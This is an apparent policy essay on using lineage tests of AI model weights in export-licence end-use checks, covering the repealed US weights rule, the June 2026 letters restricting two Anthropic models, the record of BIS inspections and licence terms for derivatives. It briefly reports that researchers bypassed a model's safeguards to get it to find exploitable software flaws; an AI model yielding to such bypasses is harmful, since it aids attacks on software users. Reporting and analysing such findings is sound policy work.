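# Lineage testing in end-use checks on licensed exports of AI model weights

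## What would be licensed, what would be checked, and where the law stands

Lineage testing compares AI models to find out whether one derives from another. If a foreign company were licensed to hold a copy of a powerful model, government inspectors could use a lineage test to help find out whether the company had passed the model on or used it to build new models that the licence forbids. No export authority has publicly reported a check of this kind. Governments inspect foreign buyers of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses, such as machine tools and advanced chips), and researchers test lineage in the laboratory, but using lineage tests in export inspections is only a proposal. The United States currently has no standing rule that would require a licence to export such a model.

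### Weights, copies and derivatives

A large AI model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by a very long list of stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce an answer. Developers set the weights through training. They start with values that produce nonsense, run vast amounts of data through the model, and repeatedly adjust each weight to improve the output. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, reasoned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the weights are the part worth guarding. The surrounding design is often public or can be reverse engineered, whereas producing new weights for a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power to run them can use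 and alter the model without asking the developer.

An inspector can see that a licensed machine tool is missing if the buyer has resold it, but when an employee copies a file of model weights, the original stays in place, unchanged. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit line in about 13 minutes.

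The holder of a copy can also make other models from it, which export lawyers and engineers would both call derivatives. Fine-tuning continues the training on a new, usually much smaller dataset and changes each weight w to w + d, where d is mostly small. Merging combines two models with the same layout, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights, a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits. A trillion weights take 2 terabytes at 16 bits, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits, and the rounding can change almost every number.

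A developer can distil a model without access to its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. A fine-tuned, merged or quantised model still carries numerical traces of the weights it came from, while a distilled model may carry traces only in its behaviour. This difference largely determines what a lineage test can do.

### The licence and the check

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient. A licence condition is a limit or duty attached to that permission, such as a ban on resale. For weights, the exporter would be the developer that applied for the licence and sent the file, and the holder would be the foreign company that keeps the file. An end-use check is a government's inspection of the foreign party, either before shipment (a pre-license check) or afterwards (a post-shipment verification).

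For model weights, an inspector would check whether the holder is keeping the licensed copy on the agreed machines and under the agreed security, whether a copy has gone anywhere else, and whether the holder has built derivatives that the licence forbids.

Inspectors can partly check custody by examining machines, reading access logs and interviewing staff. They would most need a lineage test to identify forbidden derivatives, since a model's name and paperwork reveal little about its ancestry. The test would also help when a suspected copy turns up under a new name. However, it requires a second model to compare, so it can't detect a copy that nobody has produced, such as one stored on a hidden drive.

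### The US rule on weights, from January 2025 to November 2026

On 15 January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the rule quoted above, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a new entry on the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. BIS used the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in for a model's ability and acknowledged that better measures might come along.

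The entry had large exemptions. Published weights, usually called open weights, fell outside it. So did any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one. For everything else, exporters needed a licence for every destination. BIS would presume denial, except for 18 allies and partners, including Australia and the United Kingdom, where it would presume approval. Companies headquartered in those countries often did not need a licence, and could keep weights in third countries other than Macau and states under a US arms embargo. They had to store the weights in a facility that met set security standards, according to the regulation's text as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

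Under the rule, a developer who trained an open model further stayed exempt if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of a benchmark figure if that was higher. Where the rule covered weights made abroad with US-controlled chips, a note extended it to versions modified by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". Both provisions made a model's ancestry legally significant, and an official enforcing either one would eventually have had to determine which model a given set of weights came from.

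Nobody enforced either one. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that this announcement was also a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force, that the government had five years to pursue violations, and that companies would be wise to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

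That limbo ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations and confirmed that BIS had never enforced them. The new rule removed 4E091 from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim rule, open to comment until 19 January 2027, and it regulates access to computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. A foreign data-centre company may therefore have to account to BIS for its chips and the customers who use them, but no control-list entry covers the model weights it stores.

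### The June 2026 letters

Between the GAO's finding and the formal repeal, Commerce used another instrument to restrict two AI models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its two newest models: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, the same class of model with some cybersecurity safeguards removed, for vetted organisations. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer, and barred access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world without one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

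BIS acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly routine for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, the government was worried by a report from Amazon, whose researchers said they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic disputed the report's significance.

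The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick lifted them on Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He left Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported from the letter. About 100 organisations got Mythos 5 back. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, after Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the reported workaround more than 99 per cent of the time. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the June letter had needed no review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026).

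### Whether access is an export

US export rules cover sending an item out of the country and the "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside it. It is disputed whether anything is exported when a person abroad types a question into a model running on an American server and reads the reply. The most careful public treatment, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, disagrees with Commerce and concludes that nothing is. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has long classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

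Commerce would probably reply that if a rival can train on enough of a model's answers, a process called distillation, then access gradually gives the model away. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software, where the rules exclude a program's machine-readable form from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to something like the source code. The analogy is good, though distilling a model may be much easier and cheaper than the essay assumes. A cleverer theory is that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items. However, Lutnick's letter named the models and no particular outputs. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who raised that theory, judged the government's authority plausible and its facts unclear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A company sued on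 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later without settling the point.

Sending a file of weights to a foreign data centre raises much less of this difficulty, because something does cross the border, and even the Harvard essay accepts that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. In the June episode, Anthropic could cut off every user in the world on the day the letter came, because the models ran on servers under its control. If a foreign company had held the weights on its own disks, Anthropic could not have done this, and the government would have had to send somebody to look. End-use checks are therefore suited to weights held abroad. For hosted access, the developer can do most of what an inspection would do by using its own logs and closing accounts.

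### How a weights licence could still arise

Another letter is the quickest way to require a licence before a developer installs weights at a named foreign site. The June letter already covered exports of the models as such. BIS could attach conditions to the licence, including a duty to admit inspectors. Just Security notes that such letters often come before public rules. A new letter would need a more carefully chosen legal basis than the June one. In June, Lutnick relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries. It was a poor fit for an order against all foreign nationals and would be no better for a commercial data centre in a friendly country. He also cited a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which looks more promising as a basis for licensing weights.

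Governments could also write the terms into an agreement. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited American consortia to propose "full-stack" AI packages for foreign markets, as Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes. A package that placed weights in the buyer's country would be a good opportunity for the host government to agree to inspections. The Diffusion Rule offered a precedent for chips, since a country that gave the United States security assurances could have its chip allocation doubled.

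Congress could pass a statute that names weights as a controlled item and specifies whether hosted access is also controlled. Members were aware of the issue by June, and a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) described Commerce's move as a significant new application of export-control authority that raised important questions for the rest of the industry. BIS could also put weights back on the control list through ordinary rulemaking, though that would restore a control it removed in November.

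China is also moving towards export controls on AI models and may have them in force first. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. It exempts access through programming interfaces, websites and apps, as well as technology already published through open-source releases or academic papers. The Diffusion Rule made nearly the same distinction between using a model and having a copy of it. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but a duty to register certain transfers applied from the day of the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that within a week, a social media account affiliated with state television said two Chinese developers,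 DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

### The argument over licensing weights at all

BIS argued for controlling model weights in January 2025, mainly because a leak is hard to reverse. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could have the model's full abilities permanently, and once weights have leaked, stopping their further spread would be difficult. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers build in against, say, help with biological weapons. Licensing in stages gives time to understand each generation of models before it spreads. BIS also acknowledged that foreign firms may find good uses that American ones miss, and that US developers may need to store their models abroad to serve customers there. A licence with conditions can allow these uses while keeping some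 control over the weights.

The most serious practical objection is that the same abilities are available elsewhere. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten tries, against three of ten for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Within days of the June order, Chinese laboratories released strong models under open licences. Ten tries are too few to show which model is better, and Transformer conceded that none of this proved parity with Mythos. Lawfare went further and interpreted the new releases as responses to the order, including one from the Chinese developer Z.ai the day after it. Because a model cannot be trained overnight, the order probably changed how these models were marketed more than it changed the supply. The objection still limits any sensible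 control. The Diffusion Rule addressed it directly by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one, but under that exemption the controlled class shrinks whenever open models catch up.

Another objection is that an adversary can benefit from a model without holding its weights. A second article in Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who coaxes missile-guidance code out of a public chatbot. This is a real gap, but it is a reason to add other controls alongside those on weights, and a developer can at least monitor its own service and close accounts. The speech objection is harder to assess. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution and would build free-speech protections into any licensing regime regardless. Requiring a licence to send one unpublished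 file to one commercial customer would probably raise fewer free-speech problems than banning publication.

Copying is the difficulty that bears most directly on inspections. If a holder can copy a terabyte of weights in minutes and leave the original in place, the value of a licence condition against copying depends entirely on the chance of discovering a breach. End-use checks on goods have a long and mixed record of discovering breaches, even though inspectors could count the goods.

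### The Operator

The Operator is a hypothetical data-centre company outside the United States. By one of the routes above, the export authority has licensed it to hold one copy of an American model with a trillion weights, about a terabyte at one byte each. It may fine-tune the model for its own customers, but it may not transfer the weights to anyone, merge them with another model or distil them. The Operator also has 40 other models, which it has declared to the authority as its own work. It runs them in the same halls as the licensed model, on the same kind of machines and often for the same customers. An inspector will find the licensed copy, some number of permitted fine-tuned versions and the 40 other models, and will have only the Operator's word for where those 40 came from.

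## What end-use checks on dual-use goods have achieved

An inspector visiting the Operator would start from a procedure that US officials developed for machine tools, chemicals and electronics. Government auditors have examined that procedure several times since the 1990s and reached similar findings. A visit can usually show that a buyer exists and that an item is at the location stated on the licence. Inspectors have rarely been able to show what the buyer does with the item, and BIS has often been slow to act on a bad result.

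### How a check runs

*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, divides end-use checks into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. Export compliance specialists, analysts in BIS's enforcement arm, do the targeting. They search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers, and propose checks for approval. To schedule a check, the specialist notifies the foreign government or the company, and whoever will make the visit arranges it with the US embassy.

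An export control officer, a BIS law enforcement officer who lives abroad and covers a group of countries, usually makes the visit. Where BIS has no officer, it sends special agents from the United States on trips of about two weeks. Otherwise, it asks embassy diplomats to do the check as a "favor", as BIS officials told GAO in 2025. The officer goes to the item's final destination, tries to account for it, collects evidence such as photographs and shipping papers, and recommends a rating. The specialist then has five days to enter the results in BIS's case database, and a supervisor decides the final rating. The reporting step depends on that rating.

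| Rating | What it means | What BIS staff should do next | Checks related to Russia and Belarus, fiscal 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the item in line with the licence and the regulations | Nothing | 544 |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a breach, such as diversion or unauthorised use | Add the parties to the Watch List and open an investigative lead | 38 |
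| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused or had disappeared | Add the parties to the Watch List and consider nominating them to the Unverified List | 94 |

BIS screens new licence applications against the Watch List, which is internal, so a company on it would not know it was there. An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry that may grow into a criminal or administrative case. The public Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through a check. Shipments to a listed party face tighter restrictions and closer scrutiny, but staff have discretion over whom to nominate for the list.

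### What the checks have found

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers did about 88 per cent of the checks. BIS had 11 such posts at the start of that year, so even if every post had stayed filled, each officer would have averaged nearly three checks a week on top of travel, reports and other duties. At that pace an officer can find a machine and interview its owner, but has little time for technical work that takes days. BIS asked Congress for 18 more officers in its 2026 budget, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reported, and Congress has since provided money for hiring.

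The figures for China look much worse. BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024, against about 9.35 million exports, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That is one check for roughly every 14,600 exports. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, arguing that most American exports, such as farm goods, fall outside its jurisdiction or pose no security risk. The objection is fair, and the share of licences that BIS checks would be a more useful figure.

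BIS has no comparable defence for the 99 checks that staff left open in the database for months or years. Nobody carried out 23 of them. Officers made most of the other 76 visits, but specialists did not submit the results for a final rating on time, and half of these cases stayed open for more than a year. As a result, specialists failed to add Chinese companies to the Watch List after 13 checks with bad results, and failed to open investigative leads after five checks. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. One supervisor blamed the database, which cannot flag overdue checks.

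Of 676 checks for goods that might reach Russia or Belarus through third countries, 132 ended without a favorable rating. BIS cited this share, almost 20 per cent, as a sign that checks work, but it is weak evidence because officers found signs of a breach in only 38 cases, under 6 per cent, and could not finish the other 94. An unfinished check may involve a smuggler's empty office or an honest company that has moved. Because analysts chose buyers who looked risky, the figures can't be used to estimate how often exported goods are diverted overall.

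The State Department runs a separate programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern, with somewhat worse results. In fiscal 2025 it closed more than 350 cases and rated 27 per cent of them unfavorable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, from the same firm, put the previous year's share at more than a third. The most common cause in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. Officials had derogatory information about the foreign party in 29 cases, could not confirm that anyone had ordered or received the goods in 20, and could not confirm that the foreign party existed in nine. Only five cases involved a lack of secure storage. The two programmes' rates aren't directly comparable, because BIS would classify a refusal as unverified and the State Department classifies it as unfavorable.

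These numbers don't measure how many diversions the inspectors missed. The inspector general's auditors concluded that BIS has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

### What inspectors did on site

The most detailed study of end-use visits is still GAO's *Export Controls* (2004). From fiscal 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 dual-use licences for countries of concern, including China, India and Russia. It attached conditions to 99 per cent of them, such as a ban on military use or on connecting a machine to a wide-area network. Officials made post-shipment checks on 428 of the licences, about 6 per cent, and gave 82 per cent of those a favourable rating.

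GAO staff visited or spoke with 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia that had undergone a check. Nine reported that US officials had neither asked about the licence conditions nor tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the conditions. Commerce expected US exporters to pass the conditions on but did not require them to do so in writing. When GAO asked one Indian company for its licence conditions, the company produced the sales contract, mistaking its terms for the licence conditions.

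In 62 of the 428 checks, agents gave a favorable rating without seeing the item, sometimes because the buyer had built it into something else or taken it elsewhere. In January 2003 agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one of the cameras were out in the field, but the agents accepted the company's account and rated the check favorable. In 104 cases officials went to the importer's office and never visited the company that was using the goods.

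The agents' limited expertise was another weakness. GAO surveyed the 35 agents who had made checks, and 26 replied. More than three-fourths of those 26 had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security, sensors and lasers, marine systems or space propulsion, the fields that accounted for 89 per cent of the checks in countries of concern. About three-fourths also told GAO that judging compliance for information systems, a category that included software, was difficult or as difficult as it was easy.

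The study also contains the best example of a check that worked on a technical question. Commerce had licensed the export of semiconductor manufacturing tools to a company in China, but its agents could not have told whether the company was complying with the license conditions. In February 2003 Commerce assembled a team of engineers from its staff and the Defense Department, who spent a day learning about the tools and how to recognise a breach. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied. This is one case, and GAO did not retest the result, but it shows that Commerce could answer a hard question when it sent people who understood the equipment.

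The follow-up to unfavorable checks was less impressive. Commerce put 53 companies on its Watch List after 81 unfavorable checks worldwide, but a company on the list could still get licences. A senior official described an unfavorable check as the opinion of two individuals, which carried less weight than an agreed position among agencies. Officials also told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment check. Commerce replied that GAO was expecting too much of checks, which were one tool among several, but its own guidance at the time called them the first line of defence against illegal transfers once goods had left the country.

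### What has and has not changed since 2004

BIS now has more staff abroad and better records of their work. In early 2004 Commerce had export control attachés in China and the United Arab Emirates and was planning three more posts. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 it had 11 officers and an analyst in ten locations. Before a visit, specialists now try to get a copy of the licence and all its conditions from the exporter, although they aren't required to. In 2004 Commerce could not tell from its database whether an investigation had begun with a check, but the 2026 auditors traced 31 of the 38 unfavorable Russia and Belarus checks to an investigative lead.

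The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did a poor job of following up on end-use checks it could not complete. Among the parties to 94 such checks, BIS never put 15 on its Watch List and added 19 only after auditors asked. The slowest addition took 706 days. None of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 led BIS to add a party to the Unverified List, and eight of the 65 in fiscal 2023 did. In one case, a company did not respond to BIS and had no premises at its supposed address in Hong Kong. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

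The auditors examined 157 checks and found that specialists had left supporting evidence out of the database for 111 of them. Staff could later produce documents for 79 of those, but for seven checks they had no documents at all, not even the report of the visit. Without photographs or shipping papers, a supervisor setting the final rating has to rely mostly on the officer's summary.

What gets checked also depends heavily on the individual analyst. One looked at transactions up to a year old, another at those up to five years old, and most analysts did not mention using the official targeting guidelines when auditors interviewed them. After the inspector general complained about inconsistent selection in 2020, BIS issued guides, but they covered only data entry.

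GAO found in 2025 that BIS gave new export control officers no training specific to the job, and that their handbook and standard procedures dated from 2016. None of the four officers GAO interviewed had overlapped with a predecessor. BIS's guidance calls for officers to do pre-license checks within 14 days and post-shipment checks within 60. For firearms, pre-license checks took an average of 159 days from opening to closing, and post-shipment checks took 91. Because the database does not record the date of the visit, BIS could not tell whether the visits or the paperwork caused the delay. Commerce accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations to it, but all seven were still open in a later update of GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

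Neither 2026 audit looked at whether inspectors ask about licence conditions, which GAO had examined earlier, so it is hard to know if this has improved. Commerce's response to a separate GAO review gives some reason for doubt. GAO recommended that Commerce agree with the State, Defense and Energy departments on written guidance for using licence conditions. Commerce concurred, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further to the review's recommendations.

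BIS has promised to revise its procedures and training. According to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025), a change to the export control statute also requires BIS to send Congress annual reports related to end-use checks. But BIS refused the inspector general's request to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would push officers to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. That seems right, and a target based on risk would be better than one based on last year's budget.

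### High-performance computers: seeing the machine and knowing its use

The closest precedent for model weights is a set of checks that Commerce made on powerful computers in the late 1990s. A computer that forecasts the weather can also help to design a weapon, and an inspector can't tell by looking at it which use it is being put to. After exporters sent several such machines, without licences, to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China, Congress required Commerce to make a post-shipment check on every computer above a set speed that went to any of about 50 countries of concern. The requirement applied from November 1997.

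GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists what Commerce told its inspectors to establish. They were to record the machine's serial number, find out if possible whether anyone had upgraded it, and, if the buyer had resold it, find out where it had gone. They were to ask who had remote access, if anyone, and for what purpose. They were also to consider whether security seemed too strict for a commercial business and whether there were signs of military ownership or weapons work. These are sensible questions, and several work because the answers can provide indirect evidence of use, such as a guard post outside a supposed university computing centre.

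In the first year, exporters shipped 390 of these computers and Commerce completed 104 checks, all favorable. An unfinished check turned up two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. Outside China, Commerce checked 103 of 199 computers in one year, about half, and the law required it to check them all eventually.

GAO's 1998 study *Export Controls* reports that officials from the Energy Department's laboratories doubted that end-use checks established how a computer was being used. They said that its use was easy to conceal and that the visiting officials had no computer-specific training. They said that examining the computer's internal data could reveal its use, but that this would be costly and intrusive and would require experts.

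To verify use, a licence could require the buyer or the exporter to restrict access to the computer and inspect its logs and outputs. It could also require the buyer to accept remote electronic monitoring or short-notice visits in which officials would review the programs on the machine. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did, and that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for monitoring these safeguards. Commerce therefore never really tested whether an inspector could verify use, and left the checks to computer manufacturers, who had little reason to investigate their own customers.

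### China's terms for visits

Inspectors also need the host government's permission, and the terms can limit which items they can check, as they did in China. Before June 1998, China did not allow post-shipment checks on these computers, citing sovereignty. That month, it reached a non-binding arrangement with the United States. US officials could ask to visit a computer only if the Chinese trade ministry had issued an end-user certificate for the sale, an official statement of who is buying the item and for what. American exporters did not yet have to obtain these certificates.

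Commerce checked one of the 191 computers that went to China in the first year of the new law. Of the other 190, exporters had shipped 105 before the arrangement and 82 after it without a certificate, and requests for the remaining three were pending. BIS's predecessor required certificates only for shipments after 11 February 1999 and considered it futile to try to visit the earlier machines.

Access improved slowly. GAO reported in 2004 that China still limited the number of checks each year. That April, the US and China agreed on new procedures. USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reports that by October Kenneth Juster, Commerce's top export control official, said visits had become more routine. A BIS rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (Federal Register, 2007), required end-user statements for most licensed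 exports to China worth more than $50,000. It also let validated end users, companies the US government had vetted in advance, receive certain goods without individual licences if they accepted records reviews and possible site visits. A year later, GAO found that Commerce had no agreement with China on how to conduct those visits, eWeek reported. Commerce maintained that it could rely on the 2004 agreement, which is classified.

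In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for checks that foreign governments were obstructing. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would move to put the company on the Unverified List. After 60 more days of obstruction, it would move to put the company on the Entity List, a much harsher list of parties that need a licence for most or all US-controlled goods. BIS approved 62 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, which began that October. The deadlines probably account for part of the rise, but China also ended its strict pandemic controls that winter, which would have made visits easier anyway. The number fell to 174 the following year. The threat also depends on BIS staff nominating companies for listing, and the Russia audit found that they did so in only a small minority of unverified cases.

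Friendly governments can also limit access. In 1998 the United Kingdom, Germany and France did not let US officials make post-shipment checks on their territory. The three governments carried out the checks themselves and passed the results to the United States.

### What carries over to model weights

An inspector's visit can at most confirm that the item is still there. That is almost enough to show that a machine tool has not been diverted, but it shows very little about model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. Even an exact match with the exporter's record would not show that the weights had stayed put, because every identical copy would match too. The file has no equivalent of a serial number unless the exporter has deliberately made each holder's copy different.

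BIS makes about 97 per cent of its checks after shipment, which is reasonable for goods that take effort to move and that inspectors can look for later. But a later visit cannot undo a copy of model weights, so an export authority would do better to spend much more of its effort on pre-license checks, when it can still refuse to send the file to a company with poor security or doubtful owners. Slow follow-up would also do more harm with weights. If BIS takes 706 days to flag a company that has resold a machine, the buyer has had one machine for two years, while a leaked model can spread to any number of people in that time.

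Other lessons from checks on goods apply almost unchanged to weights. The holder needs the conditions in writing, in terms its engineers will recognise, or an inspector may again find a company consulting its sales contract to learn them. The authority has to settle access with the host government before the file leaves, because access to the 187 computers that went to China too early or without a certificate could never be recovered. The authority would also need to send specialists, since testing the Operator's 40 other models would be more like the 2003 semiconductor check than the ordinary work of an officer who makes nearly three checks a week. Sending them would be expensive, but there would probably be few weights licences at first, so the authority could afford to check every holder.

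Inspectors of model weights may be better able to tell how a licensed item was used than the computer inspectors of the 1990s were. When a weapons laboratory finished a calculation and deleted its logs, the computer carried no obvious sign of what it had computed. Fine-tuning or merging would leave numerical traces in the resulting model, giving the inspector physical evidence of how the holder had used the licensed copy, provided that the holder presents that model and allows the test. An inspector testing a distilled model would be in a position closer to that of the 1990s inspectors.

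The exporter's incentives also differ. A computer manufacturer lost nothing if its customer turned out to be designing missiles, whereas an AI developer whose weights leak loses the thing it sells. Giving the developer part of the monitoring would therefore make more sense than leaving safeguards to computer sellers did, though a developer may still be reluctant to accuse a customer who pays well.

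An inspector using the 1999 list of questions could spend an afternoon at the Operator, confirm the machine, its location, its security and who has remote access, find nothing wrong, and recommend a favorable rating. This would be a thorough visit by the standards of most past checks, but the inspector would still not know whether any of the 40 other models came from the licensed one.

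## Writing the licence so that a breach can be recognised

If a specialist tested the Operator's 40 other models and found that one resembled the licensed model, the terms of the licence would determine whether this was a breach. The credibility of the finding would depend on measurements the exporter had made before sending the weights. The authority therefore needs to settle both the terms and the measurements before export. No authority has published a licence of this kind. The nearest precedents are a repealed US rule and a set of laboratory results, most of them on models less than a hundredth the size of the Operator's.

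### Which derivatives to forbid

Researchers who build lineage tests don't agree on what counts as derived. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) count a model as derived if it was made from another by processing such as further training or compression, and as unrelated if it was trained from scratch. LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 model versions made from seven base models, also covers merging and distillation. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), it even includes models changed only by new standing instructions, which leave the weights as they were. A licence that simply forbade "derivatives" would invite an argument over which meaning applied, so the authority should name each forbidden operation.

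A compressed copy is easy to define but harder to count. Engineers can compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits or by pruning it, which *From Construction to Injection* (2025) describes as removing its redundant or less important parts. What remains is still largely the licensed weights, rounded or thinned out, so a test that compares weights should recognise it. But the licence permits the Operator to hold one copy, and a 4-bit version would be a second file, half the size, that does nearly the same work. Companies routinely make such versions to save memory, so the licence should probably allow them, treat each as a copy and require the Operator to register it.

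An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that the holder trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. In a common design called LoRA, the adapter for a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, might hold two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, or about 131,000 numbers. The computer multiplies the thin grids to get a correction, which it applies on top of the layer's own weights. An authority can clearly define an adapter as any set of numbers trained to run with the licensed weights. But a lineage test on the file alone would provide little evidence, because the file contains none of those weights. A tester would have to load it alongside the licensed copy and see whether the two worked together. If the holder permanently adds the correction to the original weights, the result is an ordinary fine-tuned model.

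Fine-tuned versions are also easy to define, and existing lineage tests handle them best. Hu and colleagues tested 693 fine-tuned or compressed versions of five base models, using only the models' replies. Their test caught a high share of these versions and almost never flagged an unrelated model. Most of the versions it missed had lost a lot of general ability. However, the Operator's licence allows fine-tuning only for its own customers, and examining the weights cannot reveal who the customer was, so the authority needs contracts and customer records to enforce that condition.

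For merges, the definition should cover any model that combines the licensed weights, or the changes made by fine-tuning them, with another model's weights. The changes need to be included because engineers sometimes subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and add the difference to another model. Engineers also average several fine-tuned versions of one model, and the licence might as well allow that, since it brings in no other model's weights. Whether a test can recognise a merge depends mainly on the licensed model's share of it. The authority shouldn't write a minimum share into the ban just because tests can't recognise smaller ones, since the holder would then know exactly how much it could use.

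It is much harder to say how much further training a model needs before it stops being a derivative of the licensed weights. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this by counting computing operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the 10²⁶ operations that brought a closed model under control, and the allowance for further training of open models was also a number of operations. A controlled foreign model stayed under control even if its owner trained it further on chips outside US jurisdiction.

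The closest precedent for the Operator is the rule's guidelines for data-centre companies that BIS had vetted. According to the text in AGORA, such a company could fine-tune a controlled model using no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original. The number is clear, but the text doesn't specify whether it limits each round of fine-tuning or all rounds combined. If each round could use a quarter of the running total, four rounds would add about 1.4 times the operations used to train the original.

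A lineage test might show that a model began as the licensed copy, but only logs would show how many operations were used to train it further. The authority should therefore test for ancestry, cap the total operations across all further training, and require the Operator to keep the logs. BIS required its vetted companies to keep compliance records for five years and produce them in an end-use check.

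The ban on distillation means that the holder may not train another model on the licensed model's replies. It is harder to apply when the Operator's customers publish replies, which may then enter the next model's training data from the web. A fair ban would cover only replies that the Operator collects itself or knowingly trains on. The Diffusion Rule does not help here, because BIS left the work of collecting and curating training data out of its operation count. That probably excluded the computing a teacher model uses to write examples for a student. Since a distilled model may carry traces of the licensed model only in its behaviour, the authority would have to rely heavily on records of the training data.

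The Operator's licence could deal with the six cases like this:

| What the Operator might make | Term in the licence | Best evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Allowed on the agreed machines, but counts as a copy and goes on a register | An unregistered file whose weights match the exporter's record |
| Adapter | Allowed, but may not leave the site | File register and transfer logs |
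| Fine-tuned version | Allowed for the Operator's own customers | Lineage test for ancestry, customer records for purpose |
| Merge | Forbidden if any of the weights come from another model | Lineage test, unless the licensed share is small |
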